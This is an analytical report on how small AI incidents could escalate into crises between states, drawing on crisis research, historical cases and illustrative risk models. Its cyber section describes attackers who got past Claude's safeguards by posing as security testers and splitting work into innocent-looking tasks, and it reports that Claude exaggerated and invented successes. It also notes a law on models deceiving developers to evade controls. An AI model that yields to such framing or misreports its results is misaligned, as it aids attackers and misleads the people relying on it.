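# How minor AI incidents could become crises between states

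## Incidents, crises and the steps between them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's output, action or failure causes harm or nearly does. Most incidents concern a company, its customers and perhaps a regulator, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or a recruiting tool screens out the wrong people. Others involve more than one country. A drone can stray into a neighbour's airspace, an intrusion into a ministry's network can appear to come from a country that had nothing to do with it, and a fake video can show a general ordering an attack. Such events may do little damage, but a government that sees one as a hostile act may retaliate.

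### What makes an incident minor

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether to include near misses, events that would have caused serious harm without intervention or luck. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, requires actual harm, which *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists as injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper classes near misses separately, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses as well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules and found that regulators tend towards the narrower definition. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" only once harm has occurred. California's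 SB 53 also covers one kind of event before anyone is hurt, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

The broad definition fits relations between states better. If an unarmed drone crosses a border and comes down in a field, the government that tracked it on radar will want to know what it was doing there, even though no one was hurt.

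Severity is harder to define. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale on which level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic. One of its cases, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, scored 2 to 3 for the harm it caused and 4 to 5 for the harm it could have caused. By the OECD's definition, a single death makes an incident serious. International politics needs a looser standard, under which an incident is minor if its direct harm is far too small to explain a war by itself. An incident that kills a few people can still be minor by that standard.

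Incident reporting will not cover many of the relevant cases. Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents to see which deserve an international response. Their test excluded a case of military AI targeting near the start because existing rules exempt military systems.

### What makes a crisis

The standard definition of a crisis comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded. Its data cover military-security crises from 1918 to 2021, according to the project's *Project Info*. Under its definition, a state is in crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of becoming involved in fighting. Most protests, expulsions of diplomats and rounds of sanctions do not meet the last condition, so a diplomatic row is usually not yet a crisis.

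All three conditions are perceptions, which matters for AI in two ways. First, the threat need not be real. Leaders who believe a forged order to attack for an hour can be in a crisis for that hour. Second, one government can be in crisis while its rival does not know anything is wrong. A state accused of an intrusion it never carried out is in roughly the rival's position.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

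Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The definition is from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, builds on it. Scholars sort escalation by what the people responsible meant to do:

- Deliberate escalation is a step up that a government chooses, knowing the other side will see it as one. It may want to gain an advantage, show resolve or stave off defeat.
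- Inadvertent escalation is an intended act that the other side takes as a step up, although its author did not expect that.
- Accidental escalation follows from an act nobody with authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised shot.

A single crisis can contain all of these. Johnson gives the example of a false flag operation, in which an attacker disguises its work as someone else's. A third party hacks a state's nuclear command system, and the victim mistakes the hack for the start of a rival's first strike. The hacker acted on purpose, but the victim is responding to its own mistaken belief about a rival that has done nothing.

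A policy brief by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes how an AI failure can contribute to each kind. On the accidental route, an offensive operation that uses AI, or interferes with an adversary's AI, causes failures its planners did not foresee. For example, code meant to blind a single radar might go on to disable a whole air-defence network. On the inadvertent route, a system that is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to its task gives decision-makers bad information, and they act on it in good faith. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make that worse. On the deliberate route, a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems, can no longer be sure that its own forces would work or survive, and decides to act first if war already looks close. CSET's underlying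 point is that commanders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty, but the technology also creates new uncertainty.

Johnson's account goes further into inadvertent escalation, starting from the work of the political scientist Barry Posen. Posen identified three causes that could turn a conventional war nuclear without anyone planning it: the security dilemma, in which measures a state takes for its own defence look threatening to others; the fog of war, meaning the confusion and missing information of any conflict; and military doctrine that favours the offensive.

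Johnson argues that AI aggravates all of them. A state that gets better at tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers may see this as prudent reconnaissance, while the state being watched may see preparation for a disarming strike. Leaders also find it harder to tell what is happening, because they have less time and far more information, some of it planted. And rivals have no shared understanding of how serious an attack with the newer weapons would be. Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Johnson argues that AI adds rungs and shortcuts, which the two sides may place differently.

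This theory is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Johnson concedes that the effect of new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis is "empirically untested". The main real case is the 2019 confrontation between India and Pakistan, in which false and doctored images spread on social media. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, Johnson says the anger these images caused led to Indian military retaliation. But the confrontation began with a terrorist attack, which would have produced calls for retaliation even without the images. Johnson is also writing about states already in a crisis or a conventional war, so the theory is better at explaining how a confrontation gets worse than how a small event in peacetime starts one.

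### From event to crisis in seven steps

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation (a technical failure, or a government's decision to use a system), action, effect and response. The model came out of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, where its simplicity helps. For minor incidents, though, the period of most interest is between effect and response, when people decide what happened and what it meant. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, makes a similar point in reply to Sisson, arguing that machine failures alone rarely cause crises and that misread intentions are more often to blame. The process can be divided more finely into seven steps, and it can stop at any of them.

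1. An event happens. Testing, a safety mechanism or luck may prevent it or keep it to a near miss.
2. Someone notices it. Plenty of intrusions go undiscovered, or come to light after they have stopped mattering.
3. A government blames someone. This is attribution: deciding who carried out an act and which government, if any, answers for it. The matter may end here if investigators find no culprit, or find a criminal gang or a fault in their own equipment.
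4. The government infers intent. If it believes the act was a mistake, it has much less to respond to. A prompt explanation helps, as does a hotline or another confidence-building measure, meaning an arrangement that reduces the risk of states misreading each other.
5. Pressure to act builds, from the press, the opposition, allies or the armed forces. Secrecy can hold it down. A public threat adds to it through audience costs, the political price a leader pays at home for backing down.
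6. The government responds. A protest or a demand for an inquiry leaves room to stop, and a mobilisation leaves less.
7. The other side answers. An apology or compensation can close the affair. Retaliation sends both governments back to the first step, this time with a real attack to argue about.

The order is not strict. A government that already distrusts its neighbour may infer intent before it has any evidence of who did it.

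AI makes it especially hard to judge whether an incident was intended. Cohen's *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical case in which a Russian anti-aircraft system near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military plane, and Moscow says that the autonomous monitoring system may have malfunctioned. Turkey cannot check this. A government that had ordered the shot could give the same explanation, so an honest government gains less from giving it. Governments can mistake an accident for a provocation, and they sometimes treat a real provocation as an accident. Lebow (1978), in *Accidentes y crisis*, the Spanish version of an American naval journal article, allows for both errors but still holds that true accidents very rarely lead to international crises. This view is central to a long dispute over whether wars ever start by accident.

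Invented numbers can illustrate why the background matters so much. Six steps follow the event. If each had a 50% chance of going the dangerous way, about one event in 64 would reach a hostile answer. If each had an 80% chance, about one in four would. Nobody knows the real figures, and Sisson notes that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely such crises are. But mistrust between two governments probably raises the odds of a dangerous turn at several steps together, so a stray drone that would be a nuisance on one border could be a serious danger on another.

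### The Dogger Bank incident

A case from 1904 went through all seven steps. That October, Russia was at war with Japan, and its Baltic Fleet was setting out for the Pacific by way of the North Sea. An international commission later investigated what happened there one night, and its report follows the events almost hour by hour. The American ambassador in London sent a translation of the report to Washington (Choate, 1905, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*).

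Russian agents had repeatedly warned the fleet's commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, that Japanese torpedo boats might attack in European waters, but he could not verify the warnings. A Russian transport captain then reported four torpedo boats, and the admiral sailed a day early. On the evening of 21 October the supply ship *Kamchatka*, alone at the rear with damaged engines, fired on a Swedish vessel and some others and reported by wireless that it was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". The admiral calculated that these boats could reach his own division at about one in the morning and ordered his ships to be even more vigilant. His standing orders already allowed an officer of the watch to fire without permission if an attack was evident, imminent and from ahead.

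Towards one o'clock the division came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull, fishing with their proper lights showing. A green rocket went up, signalling the trawlers to fish on the starboard tack, but the Russians did not know what it meant. Lookouts then thought they saw a torpedo boat about two miles off, and Rozhestvensky gave the order to fire. In ten to twelve minutes the shells killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank the trawler *Crane* and damaged five other boats. They also hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora*, which the commission suspected the lookouts had mistaken for a torpedo boat. Another Russian admiral had passed the same trawlers shortly before, turned a searchlight on the nearest, saw that they were fishing boats and sailed on.

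In today's terms, the firing was closest to inadvertent escalation. The admiral meant to fire on Japanese forces and had no wish to attack Britain. The firing also resembles CSET's inadvertent route, with people in place of an AI system. They received bad information, then saw something ambiguous that seemed to confirm it.

The squadron steamed away without stopping or alerting any port, so Britain heard the news from its own fishermen. It was clear who was to blame, but not what they had intended. *The Times* found it almost inconceivable that seamen could bombard a fishing fleet for so long without realising what it was, other newspapers called the Russians pirates, and Russia maintained that torpedo boats had been present. Britain's alliance with Japan made the quarrel more dangerous. The Royal Navy readied 28 battleships, and cruisers shadowed the Russian fleet south. Britain wanted a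 preliminary inquiry before the fleet passed Gibraltar. When Russia hesitated, the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, warned its ambassador that if the ships sailed on without calling at the Spanish port of Vigo, "we might find ourselves at war before a week is over". By then the dispute involved a threat, a deadline and a high chance of fighting, since the admiral at Gibraltar had instructions to stop the ships, by force if persuasion failed.

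Russia gave way. On 28 October, six days after the shooting, the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, announced a settlement. According to The Spectator (1904), the ships involved would wait at Vigo while the authorities established who was responsible, an international commission would investigate, and Russia would pay liberal compensation. It eventually paid £66,000. The commission, the earliest listed in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry*, sat in Paris from January 1905 and reported in late February. All five members agreed that the trawlers had committed no hostile act. A majority, with the Russian member dissenting, found that there had been no torpedo boats and that opening fire was not justifiable. They added that none of this discredited the admiral's military qualities or humanity.

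The facts came out some four months after the danger had passed. The crisis ended because Britain and Russia agreed to investigate, which gave Britain a response short of force and Russia a way to yield without first admitting guilt. Russia was already fighting one war, so it had strong reasons to accept. Poor gunnery helped too, since one battleship reportedly fired more than 500 shells and hit nothing. Britain also knew whose ships had fired, whereas governments facing an AI incident often will not know who caused it.

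### Four kinds of starting event

There are four main ways AI can cause the incident that begins a crisis. A cyber intrusion can look like the work of a state that never ordered it, either because the real culprit framed that state or because an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own) broke in without instructions. Deepfakes (audio, video or images that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen) and other fabricated media can show millions of people a threat or an atrocity before anyone has checked whether it is real. An AI model can hallucinate, presenting a false statement as fact, and analysts can pass that statement on to a leader as intelligence. A drone or another autonomous system, which performs some functions without a human directing each one, can malfunction and cross a border or open fire when nobody in authority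 meant it to.

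## How often small incidents have led to war

No war is yet known to have begun with an AI incident, so the best way to estimate the risk is to look at what followed earlier accidents, mistakes and small clashes. Some scholars conclude from this history that wars never start by accident, while others think they can and that the world has avoided some partly through luck.

### The case against accidental war

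The historian Geoffrey Blainey examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it hard to name one that was accidental. He argues that governments go to war when they are optimistic, because they expect fighting to win them something they could not get in peace. They often do not intend the war to last as long as it does, or to end in their defeat.

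In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue that a mishap can serve as a pretext for war but cannot cause one, and they apply this to the United States and China. Both men worked on China policy in the White House, and they want Washington to worry less about mishaps and more about deterring an attack on Taiwan. In 1999 an American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. People died both times and relations worsened sharply, but Pottinger and Turpin think war was never a serious possibility. They also suspect that the fear of accidents does harm, because Beijing can exploit it by flying dangerously close to American aircraft in the hope that the Americans will stay away.

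Theories of deterrence and bargaining often assume that a crisis can slip out of control and turn into a war that nobody decided on. Theorists usually point to the First World War, but in *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) argues that modern research traces it to deliberate choices, which would leave the theories without their main example.

Small incidents can lead to expelled diplomats, sanctions or limited strikes without leading to war. On 24 November 2015 a Russian fighter briefly entered Turkish airspace and Turkey shot it down. Russia responded with trade sanctions, but the two countries did not go to war. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the crises in which a non-violent act by a strong military power still drew a violent response. So even if sceptics about accidental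 war are right, someone who wants to prevent crises, and not only wars, has reason to worry about small incidents.

### The case that wars can start by accident

The economist Thomas Schelling described how governments could deliberately raise the risk of an accidental war to put pressure on a rival. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can take steps that make events harder to control, such as putting forces on alert, and wait for the rival to give way first. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". It works only if the risk is real, so it should sometimes end in war. Kapitonenko (2026), in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, concludes that a war can follow from a series of rational decisions, none of them a clear mistake, and that sorting wars into accidental and deliberate is therefore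 misleading.

Schelling also worried about false alarms. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called for nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so that they would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force rushed its new Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base onto alert with only one launch control centre working and no coded locks on the missiles. For a time, a single crew could physically have launched them, although it had no authority to do so. The political scientist Scott Sagan later discovered how weak the safeguards had been, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) retell the case in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

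Other writers put more weight on leaders. Foreign Affairs (2024) summarises two such theories. In one, military moves can create a momentum that leaders cannot stop. In the other, a leader can mistake a rival's limited action for a threat to national survival and strike hard. *How America and China Could Stumble to War*, an essay in The National Interest, lists the fog of war among the "accelerants" that could turn an accidental collision into a war.

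The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Wars are fought on orders, so if "accidental" means that nobody decided anything, Blainey's conclusion is close to true by definition. A more useful test is whether the war would have happened without the incident. Blainey's evidence also comes mostly from centuries when no small crew could have destroyed a city in half an hour. Sagan's cases are all near misses (the crew at Malmstrom launched nothing), and believers in accidental war still lack an undisputed example.

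### July 1914

Both camps cite the outbreak of the First World War as evidence. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne and his wife in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with a promise of German support, declared war on it on 28 July. Russia, Serbia's protector, had already decided on 24 and 25 July to begin secret military preparations. It ordered a partial mobilisation on the 29th and a general one on the 30th. Russia's mobilisation put Germany under pressure, because the German war plan relied on beating France before the Russian army was ready. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

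The evidence for a loss of control comes mainly from the last few days before the war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had backed Austria in the belief that Russia was bluffing. He changed course when he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. The British foreign secretary also offered to help obtain satisfaction for Austria. These efforts came too late, since news of Russia's general mobilisation soon reached Berlin. The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote of these leaders that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The political scientist Robert Jervis, in Kapitonenko's summary, drew attention to the preceding weeks, when governments issued ultimatums, mobilised and reaffirmed alliances one step at a time, often for defensive reasons, until none of them could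 easily back down.

Sceptics point to the leaders' confidence. Pottinger and Turpin note that some German commanders expected to defeat France within four to six weeks, and that most British ministers thought Germany would lose within months. Their evidence is weaker for the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, whom they cite as confident of victory both in public and in private. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a debate with Jervis and colleagues, the historian Marc Trachtenberg reports that Sukhomlinov quietly tried to let the foreign minister know how weak Russia was.

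Trachtenberg considers it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation cut short talks that would normally have led to an agreement, but he gives two reasons to doubt that the war was an accident. First, the Russians tried to keep their early preparations secret, so they knew the risk. Second, the talks began in earnest only because mobilisation had made war look real. In reply, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If he is right, the order of the mobilisations hardly matters.

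Jervis, who introduced the debate, expected scholars never to settle it. Deliberate risk-taking seems to fit the evidence better than either pure accident or a common plan. Several governments took steps they knew could bring war, and some of them hoped to stop short of it. The case matters here even if Copeland is right about Germany's aims. The assassination killed two people and by itself explains very little about a war that killed around twenty million. The assassination was so dangerous because the great powers already had rival alliances, war plans that rewarded speed, and a quarrel over the Balkans.

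### Pretexts

Some incidents come before a war without causing it. On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang. They blamed Chinese troops, seized the city and then occupied the rest of Manchuria. On the night of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles took over a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. They broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of a man they had murdered. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war, and that it did not matter whether anyone believed it.

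Germany would have invaded Poland even without the Gleiwitz broadcast. A pretext can usually be recognized because the plans and the troops are ready before the provocation occurs. Mukden is harder to classify. Pottinger and Turpin note that the army acted without permission from the government in Tokyo, though Blainey thought this hardly made the war accidental. The officers certainly acted deliberately, but for the cabinet it came close to accidental escalation, because nobody with the authority to start a war had ordered one.

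Governments put effort into pretexts for war, so they presumably benefit from them. In 1914 both sides wanted the other to look like the aggressor. When news of Germany's declaration of war reached the French cabinet, President Raymond Poincaré noted that "never has a declaration of war been greeted with such satisfaction". France needed a united public and British support, and being attacked helped it get both. A government that wanted a war today could use a real drone malfunction or a fabricated video in the same way. Better AI safeguards would remove some of these pretexts without changing whether a government wants war.

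### What the crisis records show

Historical cases are easy to cherry-pick, so it helps to look at larger collections. The latest data from the International Crisis Behavior Project cover 512 crises in just over a century, or about five a year. Wilkenfeld and Quinn find in *One hundred years of international crises, 1918-2018* that the yearly rate has held fairly steady, while "gray zone" crises, in which major powers confront each other indirectly or through proxies, have become more common.

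The International Crisis Behavior Project's data give no simple figure for how often an accident leads to war, because the project classifies triggers by the kind of act, such as verbal, economic or violent, and not by whether anyone intended it. The data also include crises that arise during a war, when the military balance turns against a state (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*), so the share of crises that involve war overstates how often a peacetime event started one. Political scientists have also compiled broader records of threats, displays and uses of force between states since 1816. A common rule of thumb is that about one in twenty of these disputes became a war. Most of the rest were too minor for historians to name.

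Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, identified 86 near crises between 1918 and 2015. These cases met every condition of the project's definition of a crisis except the last, the expectation of fighting. Some began with the kind of event that people now fear from autonomous weapons. In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one, killing 290. In 1992 an American and a Russian submarine collided near Kildin Island. The 86 cases can't be used to calculate how often near crises escalate, because the list includes only those that didn't. But they show that an error can kill hundreds of people without causing a full crisis.

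How a crisis develops depends partly on the first few moves. Beardsley and colleagues analysed 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 as a sequence in which one state provides the trigger, the other responds and the first replies, and they coded each move as violent or non-violent. When no state faced grave damage or a threat to its existence, the two sides were more likely to match each other's moves, whether violent or non-violent. Most AI incidents of the kind discussed here would have similarly low stakes, so it may matter a great deal whether the first event looks like an attack. The result deserves some caution because the data confirmed only five of the eighteen relationships the researchers had predicted, and the pattern for low stakes was roughly the reverse of what they expected.

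Nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which incidents will escalate. In *Tipping Points*, Chen, Ripsman and colleagues (2022) studied why only some near crises become crises, and found that many plausible factors predict poorly. They blame the small number of cases, the quality of the data, and a deeper problem that Gartzke (1999) explains in *War Is in the Error Term*. Leaders who could see that a dispute was going to end in a costly war would usually settle first, so the disputes that do end in war are mostly ones whose outcome looked uncertain to the people involved. A researcher who knows no more than the leaders did therefore cannot identify those disputes in advance.

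Earlier relations between states give some indication of whether a crisis will escalate. Between 1918 and 2010, two-thirds of the crises that escalated to serious clashes or war followed a period of hostility between the states.

### A model of the odds

Since no one can observe the risk from AI incidents directly, another approach is to break it into parts. Kempkey and colleagues do this for a related question: whether smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, make a war between great powers more likely. Their first model is a product of four terms:

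P(GPC | NGPC) = R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

GPC stands for great-power conflict and NGPC for non-great-power conflict. The terms are:

- R_NGPC, how often the smaller conflicts occur.
- R_inv, the chance that great powers become involved on opposing sides.
- R_esc, the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate.
- R_de, the chance that they defuse this pressure, so that 1 − R_de is the chance they fail.

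The result makes more sense as the expected number of great-power wars in a given period, because the first term is a rate, though the researchers write it as a probability.

The Cold War is hard to explain with this model because it included dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure was high but the superpowers kept defusing it. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. The commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41.4% of them. In their view, the superpowers avoided direct war because they used communication channels well, had hours to make decisions, kept some distance from their proxies, and recognised the same nuclear red lines. They fear that AI will weaken several of these conditions. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, because the superpowers might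 also have avoided direct war if the pressure had been low.

Their second model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises by the chance that such a crisis becomes a war, and then by an "instability effect", which is 1.0 if smaller conflicts make no difference and higher if they make relations worse. AI incidents could also have indirect effects. A string of intrusions might never cause a crisis but could still make two governments more likely to assume the worst about each other when one occurs.

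Kempkey and colleagues also pick out five intermediate variables that recur across their pathways:

- information environment quality, or how far leaders can trust what they see and hear;
- decision-making timeline compression, meaning less time to decide;
- great power threat perception, or how dangerous the powers believe each other to be;
- capability diffusion, the spread of advanced AI to more states and armed groups;
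- norm erosion, the weakening of rules about what states may do.

They judge only the direction in which these push, and warn that the size of the effects could be small.

The first model adapts easily to AI incidents:

expected armed exchanges per year = N × b × c × (1 − s)

N is the number of AI incidents each year that affect another state and that its government notices. The chance that this government blames a rival state is b, and the chance that the accusation grows into an interstate crisis is c. The chance that the two sides settle the crisis before anyone uses force is s. Every number in the table is invented for illustration.

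| Scenario | N | b | c | 1 − s | Armed exchanges per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.1 (one in ten years) |
| Twice as many incidents | 400 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.2 (one in five years) |
| Settlement fails twice as often | 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 (one in five years) |
| All three chances double | 200 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 (one in fifteen months) |
| Ten times as many incidents, but governments are calmer about them | 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1 (one in ten years) |

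Doubling the number of incidents doubles the risk, and so does a fall in the success rate of diplomacy from 95% to 90%, which few people would notice. The larger danger is mistrust between two governments, which can raise several chances at once. If all three double, the risk grows eightfold even if the number of incidents stays the same. The last row shows the hopeful case. AI incidents will probably become more common as more states use the technology, but governments may also learn to treat them as routine faults, so the number of incidents could rise steeply while the danger stayed the same.

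### What a record without wars can prove

If no AI incident has led to war so far, that record only puts an upper limit on the chance that an incident will, and the limit depends on how many incidents there have been. If n incidents each had the same independent chance p of leading to war, the probability of seeing no wars would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%. Unless n is small, that bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

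So 50 incidents without a war are compatible with a chance of war of up to about 6% per incident, and 300 with a chance of up to 1%. The shortcut fails for very small samples, which need the full formula. The two mishaps between the United States and China, in 1999 and 2001, rule out only chances above about 78% per incident. Because the count adds almost no support, Pottinger and Turpin's argument has to rest on their account of why leaders fight.

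A large number of incidents can also give false comfort. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, according to Kempkey and colleagues, and none led to war. That puts the upper bound on the risk of war at about 0.26% per alarm. But there were 144 alarms a year, so the yearly risk could have been as high as 31%. More alarms per year would have lowered the bound per alarm but not the bound on the yearly risk, which only more years without a war can lower. The true yearly risk was probably far lower than 31%, but the evidence for that has to come from knowing how the alarms worked and how officers checked them.

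The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, and AI incidents often will not be. Suppose 300 drones stray across borders in a year without starting a war, but all the flights trace back to ten faulty software updates, each of which made thirty drones fail in the same way. If governments treated each batch as one event, there were ten trials instead of 300, and the upper bound is about 26% per batch instead of 1% per drone. Kempkey and colleagues similarly warn that adding up their own pathways risks counting one danger more than once when several have the same driver, such as the spread of AI capabilities.

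Political tension is also a shared cause, and a more worrying one, because it can make every incident in a given month more dangerous at once. If most of the harmless incidents on record happened between states on tolerable terms, the 3/n bound applies to such states and is of very little use for estimating the risk between two governments that already expect to fight.

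## Cyber intrusions blamed on the wrong state

When a warship or a drone causes an incident, the victim can often see whose it is. A ministry that finds an intruder in its network usually has much less evidence, perhaps only the internet address of a rented server in a third country. Investigators must trace that server to a person, and the person to a government. They have made serious mistakes, although none led to a military crisis. AI now removes some of the clues they relied on and gives them new ones.

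### How investigators identify a culprit

Investigators begin with technical traces such as the malware, the servers that controlled it, the hours the intruders worked, and the language settings of the computer used to write the code. An intruder can fake most of these, and AI makes faking them easier. A model can write comments in fluent Farsi or Korean, and it can imitate a group's habits if security companies have published the group's code. AI can also leave investigators with fewer traces to compare. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a group with apparent ties to Russian espionage whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it evaded detection again.

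An intruder who uses a commercial AI model leaves a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic's records presumably helped it learn an unusual amount about some hackers in Changsha, China. It identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, which malware alone would hardly have revealed. But an attacker who runs a model on their own machines leaves no such record with anyone else. Even a provider that has logs could misread them and give the authorities the wrong name, because criminals steal the digital keys that businesses use to pay for AI access, and the activity at first appears to come from the keys' owner. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

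Analysts then compare the traces with those of groups they have followed for years, looking for shared tools, servers and choices of victim. Investigators have also for decades attributed sophisticated operations to states and crude ones to amateurs, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is responsible. It found in a separate review of 832 accounts it had banned that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they orchestrated AI, and no longer for their technical skill. Intrusions by spies, criminals and students start to look alike when they all use the same models and free attack software.

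In the spring of 2026, the French-speaking political hacker with the stolen keys, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A security service that discovered such a theft just before an election would probably have suspected a foreign government first. Still, the evidence comes from one company, which sees only its own users and chose its most notable cases. Nobody knows how much value the older clues have lost across all intrusions.

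The best evidence of who carried out an intrusion often comes from spying on the hackers themselves. In 2014, Dutch intelligence officers reportedly broke into the network of a Russian hacking group and used a hacked security camera to watch its members come and go. Such evidence is hard to fake, but a government can rarely publish it without losing the source. AI can help analysts work faster by translating and sorting intercepted messages, but they may trust the model too much and pass on its mistakes.

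Intelligence about who was behind an attack can take weeks to arrive, while attacks are getting faster. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters collective used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If something similar happened to a power company during a confrontation between states, ministers would want to respond long before intelligence agencies could identify the attacker.

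Finally, politicians decide whether to accuse anyone in public. They set their own standard of proof, and they may stay silent to protect a source or keep negotiations alive. They also have to decide whether a government is responsible for what the hackers did. *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (Szarejko and Arquilla, 2021) warns that hackers with links to a state can act on their own initiative, and that the victim can then wrongly blame that state. The students in Changsha would have posed this problem. They scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia and collected material that matched the interests of a state intelligence service, but Anthropic's account names no government that directed them.

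Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that confident attribution could become impossible, which would weaken deterrence because an attacker who expects to escape blame has less to fear (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*). Their paper supports this warning with only a few lines of argument and no data. The Changsha case suggests that some intruders have become easier to identify, at least while they use commercial models.

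### Anthropic's accusation in 2025

AI companies can now themselves accuse states of hacking. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

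The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review the result. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

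Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, relying heavily on Claude to analyse the data. That is quick for an investigation of this size, and it shows how much a provider can learn from its logs. But the report doesn't explain how Anthropic knew that the group worked for the Chinese state. According to The Express Tribune, several analysts objected that the company had not released the technical evidence other firms would need to check the claim against their own networks. The hackers had relied mostly on free, widely available tools, so their software probably did little to identify them. It is also a little odd that a Chinese state group would run a secret operation on an American company's servers when it could have used a Chinese model, although Claude may have been better at the job.

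Anthropic's attribution may well be right, since the company could see things that nobody else could. But if the attribution rested partly on the scale and professionalism of the campaign, it would be weaker today, because by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

The accusation didn't cause a crisis, but a company, not a government, chose when to make it. A foreign ministry can delay naming a culprit until a summit is over or tempers have cooled, but a company that publishes its own findings may not know that the moment is delicate.

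### Four intrusions and their first suspects

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq, and the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, reportedly warned President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyberwar. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an eighteen-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been coaching them. FBI agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February. Later that year the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks.

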